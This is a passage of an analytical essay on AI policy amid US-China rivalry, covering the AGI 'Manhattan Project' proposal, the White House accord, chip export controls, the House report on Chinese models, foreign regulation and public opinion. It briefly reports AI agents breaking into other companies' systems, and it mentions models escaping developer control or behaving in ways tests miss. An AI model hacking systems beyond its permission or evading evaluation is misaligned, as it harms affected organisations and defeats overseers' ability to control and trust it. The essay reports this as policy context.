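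Trump's remarks also show that a leader can favour racing while denying most of the danger. He allowed that some regulation was needed, but blamed the alarm on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted America to hurry partly because he thought AI was dangerous.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress establish "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission advises Congress on relations with China, so it focuses on rivalry between the two countries. Three days earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

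The timing suggests that the essay influenced the commission, but doesn't prove it. Altman had suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk in 2015, and the economist Samuel Hammond had used the phrase in a 2023 article for Politico. Hammond wanted the project to work on AI safety, but the commission's version focused on the race instead.

Congress did not create the programme the commission proposed. Trump compared his "Genesis Mission" of November 2025 to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to use AI and government data to speed up scientific research. The proposal is therefore better evidence of what some advisers thought than of what the government did.

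### Helping the American side go faster

Trump set out his own approach in July 2025, in the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025). Its foreword says that competitors are racing to exploit AI, so the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan called for less regulation, more data centres and more exports of American AI. It also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems and for government tests of the most capable models. Concern about AI therefore remained in federal policy, but as a small part of a plan to secure American dominance.

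The armed forces were moving in the same direction. In May 2026, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents this as making the American military "the premier AI-enabled fighting force". That reason is unrelated to extinction, and an army would want the same from any useful technology.

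### The White House accord

In 2026, the same administration also began to restrain American developers, very lightly. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release for risks in cybersecurity, misuse and national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced systems. The framework was confidential, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish it. A secret review may catch a dangerous model, but it can't reassure competitors because they can't tell how strict it was.

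Then OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for all AI. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" and reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

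The accord's stated purpose concerns how AI behaves. The companies promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Auditors would check whether the systems were working as their designers intended, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. But the accord does not limit how fast companies can train new models, and Trump also used the occasion to defend the rapid construction of data centres.

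Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu thought Sacks was treating the job as done, though the accord does refer vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Days later, Trump announced a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and one of its jobs is to prevent "overregulation", according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

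The task force met the companies on 3 December and gave the accord its first dates, which appear in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will monitor alignment and keep models out of systems they should not enter |
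| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance |

These dates can be used to check whether a company has kept its word, but they don't set a consequence for breaking it. Each company will also hire its own auditor. This arrangement has often failed in finance because an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

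### Chips

The American government has done much more to slow China's developers than its own. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, it restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Biden's last big addition was the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world. Part of the rule's purpose, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was to keep "countries of concern" from getting "advanced AI systems and the computing power used to train them". The rule also restricted transfers of the weights of advanced private models, but left developers free to publish weights for anyone to download. That exception suggests that the government's fear was not of the models themselves.

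Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allies. They later allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues cite this as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China. Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A frontier company uses tens of thousands to train a model. Data centres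 that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned businesses there.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop anyone from using "remote computing arrangements" with data centres abroad to get round existing restrictions. It adds that other countries must not exploit sensitive technology in ways that threaten American security. It also promises to promote the use of American technology around the world. It does not suggest that anyone, Chinese or American, might lose control of AI.

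The timing of the rule was also partly due to a scandal, a dispute between two government departments and trade negotiations with China. Investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the treasury secretary had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China during a fragile trade truce.

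Whatever the motive, fewer chips should slow Chinese AI development. But chip restrictions can also lead China to build its own chip industry and find ways to train models with less computing power, and those methods would work for everyone.

### The House chairs' report

One day after the chip rule took effect, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned American companies against Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The House Select Committee on China announced the findings in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, were using the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

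In a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs argue that China gives its AI models away to make other countries dependent on it, and that it has already begun to charge for what was once free. They compare this to the United States' experience with Huawei and ZTE. Small American telephone companies kept buying the two firms' cheap equipment after Congress called it a threat in 2012, and removing it later took years and cost billions.

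One of the report's five findings is that the Chinese models' behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests do not catch. This is a standard worry about advanced AI in general, but the report applies it to Chinese models, and its recommendations begin with the heading "Build the American Alternative". The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans asked Trump that same month to support cheap American models for the sake of economic security. If the danger were that capable models are hard to test and anyone can download them, a cheap American model would have the same problem.

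### China, the European Union and Britain

Chinese documents contain the same mixture of aims. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), released five years before ChatGPT, called AI a new focus of international competition and set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aimed to have AI devices and agents in use across more than 70% of the economy's key areas by 2027. These targets concern the spread of AI through industry and public services, and a country could meet them without building superintelligence.

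China also regulates its developers more strictly than the United States does. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. But the same rules require the output to reflect "core socialist values", so the government seems to have written them mainly out of fear of what people might read.

China expressed concern about AI itself in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023, which calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The initiative also condemns attempts to obstruct other countries' AI development, an obvious reference to US chip controls. In October 2025, China responded to those controls by restricting exports of rare earths, which chipmakers need. It cited national security as the reason, then suspended the restrictions a month later under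 the trade truce. Beijing has therefore restrained its developers, hindered its rival and helped its own side, as Washington has, but it has cited concern about AI for only a little of this.

The European Union has gone furthest in restraining its own market. Its AI Act requires the developer of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, or face fines of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. The Act's preamble mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken these requirements in late 2023, partly to protect European start-ups. At the Paris summit the EU announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act to help European business compete.

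The British government was at first the most openly worried about extinction, and it focused on testing. In July 2024, the Labour government promised to legislate for the most powerful models, but by the Paris summit it had not published a bill, though it had published a plan for faster AI growth.

### Is there a race between states?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former manager of the Future of Humanity Institute, thinks American talk of a race goes far beyond the evidence. In *The most dangerous fiction* (2026), he argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence to dominate the world "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", some of whom may believe it while others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if their government fears China more than it fears them. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote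 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Rendall and colleagues, who quote both men, agree that China does not appear to be racing. They see neither the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons nor public statements suggesting that China wants to reach superintelligence first. They compare the technology companies to earlier groups that knew more than the public, stood to gain from competition and exaggerated a foreign threat.

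This case is strong against the claim that the Chinese government is openly racing for superintelligence, but weaker against the possibility that it is racing in secret, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons. Some Chinese companies are more open than their government. DeepSeek says it is trying to build AGI, and an October 2025 NBC News report was headlined *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. China can also compete hard for customers, as the House chairs complain, without planning to take over the world. An American official who hears that China "is racing" may not ask which kind of racing the speaker means.

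If China is not racing, American preparations could still lead it to start. Rendall and colleagues say such a race would carry three risks: the United States might lose, the two countries might go to war, and both might lose control of AI. War is a risk partly because AI is harder to measure than missiles, which inspectors can count, so each side might believe it was stronger and choose to fight. A government that thought it was falling behind might also hand its nuclear launch decisions to a computer, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Disputes over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would become even more dangerous.

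Rendall and colleagues doubt that a country would currently bomb another's data centres to stop it from getting superintelligence, partly because politicians are likely to dismiss the idea as science fiction. A leader who doesn't believe in superintelligence may neglect safety, but he won't start a war over it. If growing concern convinces him that it is possible, he has more reason both to seek a treaty and to strike first.

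Their main suggestion, that countries share research on how to keep control of a superintelligence, avoids much of this difficulty. Each country has a selfish reason to share, because none gains if its rival loses control. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that stop people from firing nuclear weapons without permission. Sharing safety research would also show that a country was not trying to win at any cost. But methods that make an AI reliably obey its owner would be useful to an army too, so governments may share them less readily than the locks.

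### What voters want

Americans' answers in three polls from the autumn of 2026 point the same way.

| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September, nationwide | Have AI companies done enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% worry that they have not |
| Reuters/Ipsos, same poll | Would it be good to slow AI development? | 55% say it would |
| Quinnipiac, September | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% are somewhat or very concerned |
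| AP-NORC, published 8 October, US adults | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 64% say too fast, 8% too slowly |

The questions are paraphrased, and their exact wording matters. People can say they are "somewhat concerned" without having thought about extinction before the survey call. The finding that 55% think a slowdown would be good is a better guide to policy. But none of these results shows how many people would accept a slowdown if China kept going, a condition politicians often raise in response to such proposals. In GovAI's 2019 experiment, many people who wanted to cooperate with China also wanted more military AI.

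Voters' worries have led to some binding laws, mostly in the states. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 but signed SB 53 a year before the White House accord. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it counts a model escaping its developer's control as a possible catastrophe. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that raises tens of billions. New York passed a similar law. Neither law limits how capable a model may be or how soon a company may train the next one.

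Politicians in Washington have fought over whether states may have their own AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, to secure American "dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national policy. His administration then drafted a framework for a federal law (White House, 2026), which was still a proposal in July 2026.

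Political donations are one reason majority opinion has had so little effect. In 2025, some of the biggest individual gifts to MAGA Inc., a political fund aligned with Trump, came from people who run or invest in AI companies, according to The Straits Times. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, together gave it $25 million. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also backed Leading the Future, a fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

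The influence of the donations is easy to overstate. Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke Biden's order, and he did so before the Brockmans gave him anything. Politicians also had little electoral reason to act, since until recently few people chose a candidate because of AI. Opposition to data centres has changed that more than fear of extinction has. By September 2026, politicians of both parties were distancing themselves from data centres over electricity bills, farmland and water, while Trump stood by the industry. If local opponents stop enough data centres, they may slow AI down more than any safety law has, even though most of them will have acted over local concerns such as water.

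### Which actions needed concern about AI?

The table gives a judgement of how likely each action would have been if nobody had worried about advanced AI but everything else, including ChatGPT and the rivalry with China, had been the same.

| Action | Main effect | Fear in the stated reason | Likely without concern about advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, from October 2022 | Hindered China | Chinese power | Probably, in some form |
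| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Encouraged testing | AI | No |
| EU duties for the largest models, 2024 | Restrained developers | AI | Probably not |
| Proposal for an AGI project, 2024 | None so far | China | Unlikely in those words |
| *Winning the Race*, 2025 | Sped up America | Rivals | Yes |
| White House accord, 2026 | Restrained developers slightly | AI that hacks | Perhaps, after the break-ins |
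| Remote access rule, 2026 | Hindered China | Chinese power | Yes |
| House chairs' report, 2026 | Urged limits on Chinese models and support for American ones | Dependence on China | Yes |

Most government actions that restrained a country's own AI developers depended on concern about AI risk, but most that sped up its developers or hindered a rival did not. America restricted Huawei for reasons unrelated to extinction risk, and it would probably have treated any technology as useful as AI the same way. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so some law was coming anyway, but the duties for the largest models came out of the debates about AI in 2023.

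The chip controls are a less certain case than they look. In 2019, Jason Matheny, who had once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, founded a research centre at Georgetown University with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its researchers recommended keeping chipmaking equipment from China, and Matheny went on to advise Biden's White House until a few months before the first controls. People who worried about advanced AI helped make the case for the policy, even though officials justified it by citing China's military. Without them, the controls might have come later or covered less. The controls could have slowed the race by denying China chips, or sped it up by convincing China's leaders that they were in one, depending mostly on what those leaders concluded from the policy.

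The proposal for an AGI project is the clearest case of a warning backfiring. People worried about AGI had spent twenty years explaining what it was and why the first country to build it might rule the world, and the commission adopted only that part of their argument. Without them, the commission would still have worried about China and would probably have asked for more spending on AI.
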